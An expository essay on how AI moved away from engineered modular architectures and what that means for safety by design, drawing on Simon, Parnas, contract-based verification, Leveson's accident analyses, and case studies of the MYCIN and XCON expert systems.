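# The retreat from engineered modular AI architectures and what it means for safety by design

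## Why engineers build safe systems from separate parts

In a modular AI architecture, people divide a system into parts, give each part a job and fix in advance what the parts may pass to one another. The best-known AI systems of the 1970s and 1980s had this form, as did many later ones. Programmers wrote medical advisers as lists of separate rules, roboticists stacked simple behaviours in layers, and the builders of self-driving cars used separate programs for perception and planning. Neural networks that learn the whole task at once have displaced most of these designs, usually because they perform better. But engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power rely heavily on a machine's division into parts to show that it is safe, and a network trained as a whole has no such division.

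A module is a part of a system that engineers can build, test and replace through a stated interface. The interface is the agreed form and meaning of what passes between two modules. If one module sends another a number, for example, engineers must also agree on what it measures and in what unit, such as distance in metres. Coupling is the degree to which one module's behaviour depends on another's internal workings. End-to-end learning means training one system from raw input to final output, without designers fixing the steps between.

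Engineers can build a self-driving car's software from separate modules or as a single network. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes the typical modular design, in which eight separate vision components feed modules that fuse the data and work out where the car is, other modules plan a path, and a controller follows it. Engineers can train most of these modules from data, so a modular system need not be written by hand. In an end-to-end car, a single network turns camera images into steering commands, and training determines the steps in between. Engineers hope the modular design will allow safety by design, which means making harm unlikely or impossible through a system's structure rather than by correcting its behaviour afterwards.

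### When a part can stand alone

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon worked out when part of a system can be studied by itself. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions within them. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles let through a lot. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

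In the heat equations, each pair of cubicles has a coefficient r, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. This coefficient is large within a room, at most a small number ε across a room wall, and zero between cubicles that share no wall. So each room's short-run behaviour is almost independent of the other rooms, and its long-run behaviour depends on them only in aggregate. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to measure it.

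Engineers who test a part alone are assuming that it interacts only weakly with the rest of the system. Simon called this property of systems near-decomposability. He thought it was common in nature but present in only a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, and he suspected that complex systems without it might largely escape human understanding. Nobody designs boundaries between parts into a network trained end to end. Training may produce some anyway, but engineers then have to find them.

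Simon also uses two watchmakers to illustrate how much work a mishap can destroy. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus's watch falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only about five parts' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of a call while adding any one part is 1%, Tempus finishes only about 44 watches in a million attempts (0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), and he takes roughly 4,000 times as long as Hora to make each watch.

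Simon explained why dividing a system helps, and ten years later the software engineer David Parnas asked how to choose the divisions. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, took a small indexing program that reads lines of text, forms every version of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The obvious division follows these steps, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing. All four work on the same table in memory, where characters are packed four to a machine word, so every module has to change if the packing does. In his alternative, a single module stores the lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line nine. A new packing then requires changes only to the storage module. Parnas called the principle information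 hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works inside.

Parnas warned against making each processing step a module, which was and still is what most people do first. The usual AI pipeline of seeing, then predicting, then planning is divided this way, so we should expect its interfaces to be fragile. He also pointed out that his two programs might be identical once assembled into running code, because the division existed in the text that people read and change. Information hiding therefore makes a program easy to repair but does not by itself stop a fault from spreading while the program runs. Making a part easy to replace also does not make it correct. A system has syntactic modularity if people can add or remove a part without rewriting the others, and semantic modularity only if each part also stays correct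 no matter which others are added or removed.

### Six safety properties

Parnas listed shorter development time, flexibility and comprehensibility as the benefits of modules, but not safety. To make a machine safe, an engineer needs its parts to have more specific properties, and the parts of an ordinary car have most of them.

| Property | Meaning | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | People can inspect what one part hands to the next | A mechanic puts a gauge on the brake line and reads the pressure |
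| Part-by-part testing | Engineers can check a part alone, against its own requirement | The maker wears out brake pads on a bench, with no car attached |
| Fault containment | A failure in one part leaves the others working | A leak in one of the two brake circuits leaves the other circuit braking |
| Local repair | People can fix one part without reworking the rest | New pads go in and the engine stays as it was |
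| Limited authority | A part can take only the actions its task requires, whatever it computes | No fault in the wiper motor can turn the steering wheel |
| Traceable failure | Investigators can follow a bad outcome back to the part responsible | The car pulls left under braking, and a check of each wheel turns up the seized brake |

A design can have some of these and lack others. Readable results and local repair can come from a good drawing and good source code. Fault containment and limited authority need a barrier in the machine itself, while it runs. (In a car whose radio and brakes share a data network, the maker has to enforce limited authority, because the wiring no longer does.)

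Barriers also get in the way, so designers sometimes leave them out. Nearly all ships have watertight compartments below the waterline to contain flooding. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had an open car deck with no dividers so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, and for years this caused no harm. Then the ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, water ran across the deck as the ship turned, and 193 people died. The engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that the open doors were not enough to cause the accident, because a sister ship had once made the crossing with its doors open and arrived safely.

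Building a system from separate parts can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. Suppose a machine has five stages in a row, and 100 different conditions matter to each stage. If the interfaces hold, meaning that nothing reaches a stage except through its interface and that the 100 conditions cover everything that can arrive there, then 5 × 100 = 500 tests cover the machine. If any stage's behaviour can depend on the condition of every other, there are up to 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations to test. At one test a second, the 500 tests take under nine minutes and the ten billion take about 317 years. Even limited interaction adds many tests. If each stage interacts only with its immediate neighbours, the four neighbouring pairs need 4 × 100² = 40,000 tests. Passing all 500 tests is no evidence that the interfaces hold, so engineers have to establish that separately.

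### Contracts between parts

Computer scientists have a formal method for building safe systems from separate parts, called assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to Amir Pnueli. Each part must meet its own specification, and the specifications together must imply what the whole system has to do. Because a part's behaviour depends on what surrounds it, its specification must cover its inputs as well as its outputs. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumptions about the part's inputs and G is the guarantees about its outputs. A part is valid if it satisfies "if A, then G", and an environment is valid if it satisfies A.

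Suppose a car has an obstacle detector and a path planner. The detector assumes visibility of at least 100 metres and guarantees a list of every stationary obstacle within 60 metres, with each position accurate to within half a metre. The planner assumes such a list and guarantees a path that stays at least 1.5 metres from every listed position. The combined contract is that, given at least 100 metres of visibility, the path stays at least one metre from every stationary obstacle within 60 metres. This contract doesn't mention the list, which is internal to the pair, and engineers can derive it without testing the two parts together.

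"If A, then G" is true whenever A is false, so in fog the detector can list nothing and still satisfy its contract. Learned parts make it necessary to use probabilities, but the same problem remains. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability that a run of the system satisfies "if A, then G". Suppose fog breaks the assumption on 10% of runs, and the detector misses something on 2% of the clear ones. The contract then holds on 98.2% of runs, but this figure counts every foggy run as a success, so it means little without a second figure for how often the assumption holds.

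Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, therefore want a learned part to pass far more than its answer through its interface. A perception module that reports a pedestrian should also pass on the evidence, an uncertainty estimate, the place and time for which the report is valid, and the operating conditions under which it can be relied on. When those conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown". They add that writing these requirements into a contract guarantees nothing, because the contract only records what the engineers expect and someone still has to check that the module meets it.

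### Certification, and what machine learning does to it

Certification applies the same divide-and-check idea to whole projects through the V-model. Engineers work down the left branch of the V, identifying hazards, writing requirements for the system and breaking these into requirements for subsystems and components. They build the components at the bottom, then work up the right branch, testing what they built against the requirements. The National Academies committee explains that designers also divide up the risk by determining how much the public will tolerate from the whole machine and then setting a target for each subsystem and component. They present the evidence that they have met these targets in a "safety case", a structured argument for regulators. The whole process relies on each component having a written statement of what it should do.

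A learned component has no explicit specification, only a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. The National Academies committee notes that safety between those examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, ask what an engineer is supposed to verify against when no explicit specification exists. They judge systems made of fully declared components easier to fit into standard assurance arguments than systems derived from data. But they also see a problem with older AI, because an expert system's rules are explicit but the behaviour that emerges when the program combines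 them isn't documented.

On ImageNet, a standard test of image labelling, researchers regard a 5% error rate as excellent, while safety standards require failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The National Academies committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is a little unfair, since one mislabelled image is not yet a failure of the car, which captures many images of the same pedestrian. But the gap remains large even with a generous allowance for repeated images, and a detector may get an overturned lorry wrong in every frame if its training data included none.

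The committee would keep components. It wants engineers to specify each learned part by the amount and variety of its training data, to calibrate its stated uncertainty, and to give it a novelty detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can test the detector only on novelties they already have, so the result is valid only if future novelties resemble those. The committee concedes that nobody can check this before deployment, which means that, in the language of contracts, no one can fully confirm the assumption A in advance.

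### Leveson's objection

Leveson's deeper complaint applies even when every part has a written specification and meets it. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of the system, never of a component, and that it is distinct from reliability. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbourhood. A car can crash with working brakes if the driver presses them too late. She worries most about component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its requirements but the way the parts work together causes a loss.

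Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. Its software shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also went off when the legs unfolded during the descent, as expected for such legs. Others on the project had told the software engineers that the signal meant landing. Their program acted correctly on that signal, but it shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed.

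NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) gives a slightly different account. It calls the premature shutdown the most probable cause, though the lander sent no data during its descent to confirm this, and blames inadequate software design and testing. The software requirements did not include clearing spurious signals. The contractor tested the landing system before launch with wrongly wired sensors, and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. When engineers later tested a similar lander, the sensors tripped in four runs out of five, Spaceflight Now reported. Leveson is right that no amount of testing the legs or the software separately would have exposed the problem, but one correctly wired test of the two together very probably would have.

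NASA had lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, less than three months earlier. The contractor had supplied navigation data in English units where the specification called for metric. This broke the contract, and a check at the interface would have caught it. No such check could have helped the Polar Lander, because every part met its contract but the contracts together did not ensure a safe landing. The two losses violated different requirements of assume-guarantee reasoning, and engineers have much better tools for the Orbiter's kind of failure. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, still urges engineers to shift their effort from making components reliable to enforcing constraints on what the whole system does.

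The legs and engine software would have interacted just as dangerously inside one large learned controller, and investigators would have had no touchdown signal to find, so none of this is an argument for undivided systems.

After checking every part, an engineer can claim only that the system meets its requirement if the assumptions hold and the contracts together imply that requirement. Zheng and colleagues hold learned parts to the same standard. A strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the integrated system is safe, and even a mathematical proof about a model is of practical use only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the surrounding system. The conditional claim is still useful because it gives investigators a list of assumptions to check. Engineers can make a stronger claim when a part has limited authority, because that claim doesn't depend on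 the part behaving well. A wiper motor with no link to the steering cannot steer the car, however badly it fails. Run-time assurance, in which a simple checked monitor takes over from an untrusted controller near a safety limit, relies on the same idea.

### Two accounts of the retreat

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers the best-known explanation of why AI researchers gave up separate parts despite their usefulness. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, describes a pattern he sees across 70 years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and eventually a rival method does better by applying far more computation to search and learning. A program using massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with learning from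 self-play succeeded at Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton concludes that people should build in only general methods for making discoveries, not what they have already discovered.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had built famous robots out of designed layers, replied within a week. Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, argues that human design never left and has merely moved. The image-labelling networks that Sutton admires contain a front end that people designed, so that the network need not learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the network's architecture, assemble and label its training data, and design special chips to run it. Leave something out and the system suffers: Brooks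 cites a network that took a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed limit sign, a mistake no person makes, because people know that stop signs are red. He wants researchers to count the total cost of a solution, human ingenuity included. (He also expected slowing hardware progress to make Sutton's programme impractical, and events have overtaken that forecast.)

Neither essay is about safety. Each of Sutton's cases has a score, such as games won or words recognised, but none of the scores measures whether anyone could test, repair or contain the winning system. He could be entirely right about ability even if the six properties were lost. Brooks's point doesn't show that they would survive either. A network's built-in tolerance for where an object appears is designed by humans, but it isn't a module that an inspector can take out and test. Training data is more promising, given that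 the National Academies committee wants to treat it as the specification.

The two accounts predict different histories. If Sutton is right, designed parts should have lost wherever computation kept growing and there was a score to improve, whatever their safety merits. If Brooks is right, each supposedly undivided successor should contain a good deal of human-designed structure in its architecture, data or hardware, and some of that structure might serve the old parts' safety functions. Both men assume the old designs contained the knowledge and separation their builders intended. Where the parts were less separate than they looked in the diagrams, less safety was lost than either account would suggest.

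## Expert systems built from rules: MYCIN and XCON

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules, separate from the general program that applies them. Researchers began building them in the late 1960s, and in the 1980s companies sold them as a substitute for scarce and expensive experts. The rules looked easy to separate because each was only a few lines long, a specialist could read it, and a programmer could add or delete it without touching the rest. Two of the best-known systems were MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and XCON, which worked out how to put together computers. Both did their jobs well, but their rules depended on one another far more than they appeared to.

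### How MYCIN reached its advice

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics, often before a laboratory had identified the organism causing the infection. The team wrote rules based on knowledge from specialists in infectious disease. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, examines RULE543, which he calls the steroids rule. It has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

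The numbers are certainty factors, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in a conclusion. They are not probabilities, so 0.4 doesn't mean 40% of such patients have *E. coli*.

MYCIN used backward chaining, working back from the question it had to answer. To find the organism causing an infection, the program collected every rule that drew a conclusion about organisms and tried them in turn. Each condition of a rule became a new goal, and the program looked for rules that could settle it. When it had no rules for a goal, it asked the doctor.

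A doctor could type WHY to see the reason for a question. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, question 23 is whether J. Smith is a compromised host, meaning a patient with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY displays a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second displays RULE395, by which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third displays RULE543 and shows that its first three conditions already hold, leaving only the one about steroids. The doctor answers no to question 23. When asked afterwards how it knew that the patient had not received steroids, the program prints the rule number and the question number.

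HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to its grounds. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which the user asks how MYCIN established that an organism can live with or without oxygen. The program prints the number of the rule that led to this conclusion, with its certainty factor of 0.8. When the user asks the same about the result of a stain test, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user had answered.

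The mechanism was simple. As the program ran, it stored a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded. The WHY command moved up the tree, and the HOW command moved down it. The team had composed all the rules from about 60 standard building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. The explanations were therefore printouts of steps the program had taken, rather than an account composed afterwards. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) traces the idea to a debugging command that Shortliffe had added to see which rule was running.

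A readable chain of reasoning can still contain a weak step, as J. Smith's case shows. MYCIN never asked about steroids but inferred with full certainty that the patient had received none, because the doctor had answered no to a broader question. A doctor who answered no without thinking of steroids would have disabled RULE543 and discovered this only by typing WHY three times or by asking afterwards.

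### A blinded evaluation, but no ward test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked difficult and varied cases from hospital records. For each case the team collected ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, seven from Stanford physicians, one from a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that any came from a computer program.

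| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
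| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best-rated faculty member. Ten cases are enough to place it in the same class as the specialists, but not to show that it was better. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs. Penicillin did cover the organism in all three. The treating doctors also covered every organism, but they did so by prescribing broadly. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

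In two earlier trials, evaluators who knew they were judging a program approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice. The team found this discouraging. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain in *The Problem of Evaluation* that nobody knew how high a score was possible until human specialists went through the same process in the third, blinded trial. The specialists agreed with one another less than 75% of the time.

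The team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives several reasons, none of which is bad advice. Most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and felt no need for help. To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to fix the design's weaknesses in a new system. From late 1978 MYCIN was a demonstration program. Within five years its rules were badly out of date because drug companies had introduced a new generation of antibiotics.

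The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy, and Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in 1981. It took five to seven minutes at the terminal and replaced a paper form that the doctor would have filled in anyway. A rule-based program could be adopted in a clinic if it fitted into the doctors' working day.

### Reasons that the rules left out

Clancey discovered the limits of MYCIN's explanations when he tried to teach with them. His tutoring program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules in sessions with medical students, and he expected he could simply reuse the WHY and HOW machinery. To his surprise, it did little for students, because the rules did not include the specialists' reasons for them.

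RULE543 links steroids to *E. coli* but doesn't include the reason. A doctor can explain that steroids suppress the immune system, which gives bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the gut a chance to cause an infection elsewhere. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about why the rule exists. MYCIN lacked the knowledge to do this, and so did a student who had only the printed rule.

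The order of conditions within a rule also carried knowledge that nobody had written down. MYCIN checked for meningitis before it asked whether the infection was bacterial because whoever wrote RULE543 had put the conditions in that order, and the program didn't record the reason. MYCIN tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, which had no medical meaning, so alcoholism, a condition in RULE535, came up before steroids, a condition in RULE543. A student who asked why one question came before another could mistake this numbering for medical strategy. Some rules existed only to control when others ran, but they had the same if-then form as the rest, so a reader couldn't tell them apart.

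As a result, people who had not written the rules found them hard to change. Buchanan and Shortliffe accept much of this criticism in *Major Lessons from This Work*. They list seven kinds of link that a rule could express in the same format, from a chance association (such as more left-handed than right-handed patients with *E. coli* at one hospital) to a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods). Another hospital should discard the chance association and must keep the definition, but its staff cannot tell from the format which is which. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) add in *Expert Systems* that systems of this type often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. If we treat a rule as a contract between parts of a system, the contract leaves out some of its assumptions.

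### Why a rule's strength depends on other evidence

Better documentation would have answered much of Clancey's complaint, but it would not have solved a mathematical problem that two other Stanford researchers described. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) argued that people who praised rules as modular were confusing syntactic with semantic modularity. All rules are syntactically modular, and rules of pure logic are also semantically modular. For example, "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" remains true no matter what else a programmer adds. But a rule with a certainty factor other than 1 or −1, they argued, is rarely semantically modular.

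They write the requirement as CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅), where H is a hypothesis, E is evidence for or against it, e is anything else already known, and ∅ means that nothing else is known. E must count for or against H equally strongly whether or not anything else is known. MYCIN's design assumed this by storing a single number for each rule.

MYCIN's designers had also wanted certainty factors to have other sensible properties, such as giving the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. Heckerman and Horvitz report that any measure with these properties must rise and fall with the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. One formula that fits MYCIN's method of combining evidence is CF = (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when it is at most 1. With this formula, the 0.4 in RULE543 means that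 its conditions are about 1.7 times as likely if *E. coli* is the cause as if it isn't.

Suppose someone has one of three urns and considers each equally likely. The first contains equal numbers of white and black balls, the second only white balls, and the third only black balls. She draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. How strongly does a black ball support the hypothesis that she has the mixed urn?

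If the black ball comes first, her belief in the mixed urn stays at one third. The mixed urn gives black half the time. If she doesn't have the mixed urn, she is equally likely to have the all-white urn, which never gives black, or the all-black urn, which always does, so the chance of black is again one half. The ratio λ is therefore 1 and the certainty factor is 0.

If she has already drawn a white ball, she can rule out the all-black urn, so the only alternative to the mixed urn is the all-white one. The all-white urn cannot produce a black ball. When a black ball appears, λ is therefore infinite, the certainty factor is 1, and she is certain that she has the mixed urn.

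The rule "if the ball is black, the urn is mixed" needs a strength of 0 when the black ball is drawn first and 1 when it follows a white ball, so no single number works for both cases. By symmetry, a white ball drawn first also leaves belief in the mixed urn at one third. A program that fixed each rule's strength based on a first draw would combine zero with zero and stay at one third, although the two draws together prove that the urn is mixed. A programmer could add a rule for the combination, "if both colours have appeared, the urn is mixed", but would have to know how the two pieces of evidence interact, which separate rules were supposed to make unnecessary. Ten pieces of evidence have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

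Heckerman and Horvitz show that the problem is general. When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, semantic modularity holds only if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of the others. A case with two urns can meet this condition. Suppose one urn has one white ball and two black, the other has two white and one black, and someone draws from one of them, putting each ball back. A white ball then always has a certainty factor of −0.5 for the first urn, whatever was drawn before. With three or more mutually exclusive possibilities, the condition cannot hold if more than one piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis.

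Evidence that points to several hypotheses causes a second difficulty. Heckerman and Horvitz borrow a story in which a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. He hurries home, remembering that an earthquake set it off last time, and then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. The alarm was good evidence of a burglary, but the news makes it much weaker. The rule "If the alarm rings, there is a burglar" therefore has no fixed strength either. RULE543 has the same structure, because one set of conditions points to three organisms.

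MYCIN nevertheless matched the specialists. Heckerman and Horvitz did not measure how often the fault changed its advice, and the effect may have been small. MYCIN's developers had also run about a hundred cases through the program by 1973, revising the rules whenever they found a problem. Numbers tuned together can produce good advice even if hardly any of them is right on its own. That would also help explain why outsiders had such trouble changing them.

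As a replacement, Heckerman and Horvitz favoured the influence diagram, a close relative of the belief networks that Judea Pearl was developing at the time. An arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the items with arrows into it. The table for Holmes's alarm has four rows, covering a burglary, an earthquake, both, and neither, so it can represent the interaction that the separate rules handled incorrectly.

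A weaker form of modularity survives in these diagrams. Suppose Holmes realises that it is 1 April, and that he played a trick on this neighbour a year ago. He adds an item for April Fools' Day and looks over the whole diagram to decide where its arrows belong. He needs only one, to the phone call, so he revises that table and leaves the tables for the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake as they were. Tables grow quickly, since an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. But every missing arrow is an explicit claim that two things do not affect each other directly, so a critic can dispute it, whereas MYCIN's rules depended on such claims without anyone having stated them.

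### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON's rules had no certainty factors, so the urn argument doesn't apply to them. If uncertainty had been the only thing that made rules depend on one another, XCON's rules should have stayed independent as their number grew.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose computer parts from a long list, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Technical editors had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would work together. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program, which he called R1 and DEC renamed XCON. It took a customer's order, added whatever was missing, and drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components should go.

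The program worked forward from the order. It kept a description of the order and the partly completed layout in a shared working memory. On each cycle it found the rules whose conditions matched that memory, chose one and applied it, which changed the memory for the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) prints one of the rules. It applies when the program is placing modules in a box, has picked a certain kind of terminal interface that has no panel space yet, and has found a circuit board with enough free slots. The rule then switches the program to checking panel space.

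McDermott wrote the first version of XCON, with about 250 rules, in three months of work. It could configure simple orders correctly, and he guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. DEC then had six experts check its configurations for 50 real orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them involved a finer level of detail than human configurers worked out. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980.

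By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The historian Thomas Haigh (2024) writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. At 1,000 steps an order, the accuracy implies only a few errors per 100,000 steps, but also mistakes in 1,600 to 4,000 of the 80,000 orders. That accuracy is excellent for an office task but far below what safety standards require of critical subsystems.

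XCON was hard to maintain. In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC engineer Polit (1984) calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's own group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the program, which had grown to about 1,000 rules. It had 2,500 by the time Polit wrote. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. They judged that the program performed satisfactorily but reported that it was getting harder to change.

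DEC's products kept changing, and any program for the job would have had to change with them. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. This turnover explains the number of changes but not why each one became harder, even though McDermott had found it straightforward to add rules in 1979.

McDermott's own description of the design suggests an answer. When several rules matched, the program relied heavily on choosing the most specific one. A new rule for a special case could therefore stop an older, more general rule from firing, even though nobody had edited the older rule. McDermott also grouped the rules by subtask so that each could assume certain things about the layout. This kept the rules short, but a change to one subtask could break an assumption in another.

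XCON's rules also all read and changed the same working memory, so they constantly affected one another, even without uncertainty. In the textbook case for rules, this arrangement was a strength because no rule calls another, so a programmer can remove one without leaving broken calls elsewhere. Parnas had objected to the same arrangement in his indexing program, which used a shared table.

DEC responded by beginning to rewrite XCON in a new language, RIME, to make it easier to maintain. RIME was also rule-based, so DEC evidently still wanted to use rules but thought they needed a better structure around them. Soloway and colleagues assessed the rewritten program's potential while the work was still going on, so their paper cannot show whether it stayed easy to change over years of use.

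### Why companies gave up on expert systems

Haigh writes that companies bought software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Few other firms could afford a staff that size, particularly as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

The founders of the expert-system companies offered other, conflicting explanations at the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018). Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had produced MYCIN, repeated what the president of Fujitsu's laboratories had told him in the 1980s, that getting the knowledge was too hard. Doug Lenat blamed the tools, saying that customers bought elaborate software, couldn't understand most of its features and turned them off. Brad Allen's company took in a million dollars a month almost as soon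 as its product shipped, but he came to think that government money and curious early adopters had made the market look much bigger than it was. Others blamed the managers they had hired.

The speakers were recalling these events thirty years later and had reputations at stake. The evidence from MYCIN and XCON best supports the analyst Paul Harmon's point at the meeting that a cutting-edge set of expert rules goes out of date within a year or two unless someone keeps working on it.

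Some expert systems survived the collapse. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, notes that the market turned out to be roughly a tenth of the predicted $4 billion. Gill also followed up commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and found that most had fallen into disuse by 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but it relied on publications, and companies seldom publish articles about systems they have abandoned. Gill's figure is therefore the better guide to how many systems survived.

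The expert systems market slumped about twenty years before the revival of neural networks, which Haigh dates to the 2010s. In between, as Haigh describes in a later column, AI research moved toward probabilistic methods. Sutton's account of the retreat therefore fits only in part. Building in human knowledge helped at first and then stalled, but buyers left before any method using more computation had outperformed the rules at the same task. Brooks made his point about counting human labour to defend designed structure, but the cost of that labour caused most expert systems to fail.

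### How the rules did on the six safety properties

| Property | MYCIN | XCON |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Strong: WHY and HOW show the steps but not the medical reasons | Partial: each rule is readable, but an order takes about 1,000 steps |
| Part-by-part testing | Weak: a rule's correct strength depends on other evidence | Weak: a rule's effect depends on which other rules exist |
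| Fault containment | Weak: a wrong conclusion feeds every rule that uses it | Weak: a misplaced part affects every later step |
| Local repair | Good for the authors, poor for anyone else | Good at 750 rules, poor at 6,200 |
| Limited authority | Strong: the program only gives advice | Strong: the program only produces a plan for assembly |
| Traceable failure | Strong: the program records every rule it tries | Good: experts could trace mistakes to their source |

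Later designs had the most trouble matching the traceability of expert systems. During XCON's 50-order test, the experts sent mistakes in the rules to McDermott and mistakes in the component descriptions to a DEC engineer, who fixed them before the next batch of orders. A neural network is not built with separate places for its method and its facts, so engineers cannot divide the repair work this way.

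MYCIN and XCON were tested less rigorously than their rule format seemed to allow. Evaluators judged MYCIN's finished prescriptions and XCON's finished layouts rather than individual rules. They had little choice with uncertain rules, because a certainty value such as 0.4 cannot be checked apart from the rest of the rule set. Kroll and Berzins's complaint about the undocumented behaviour of combined rules applies to both programs.

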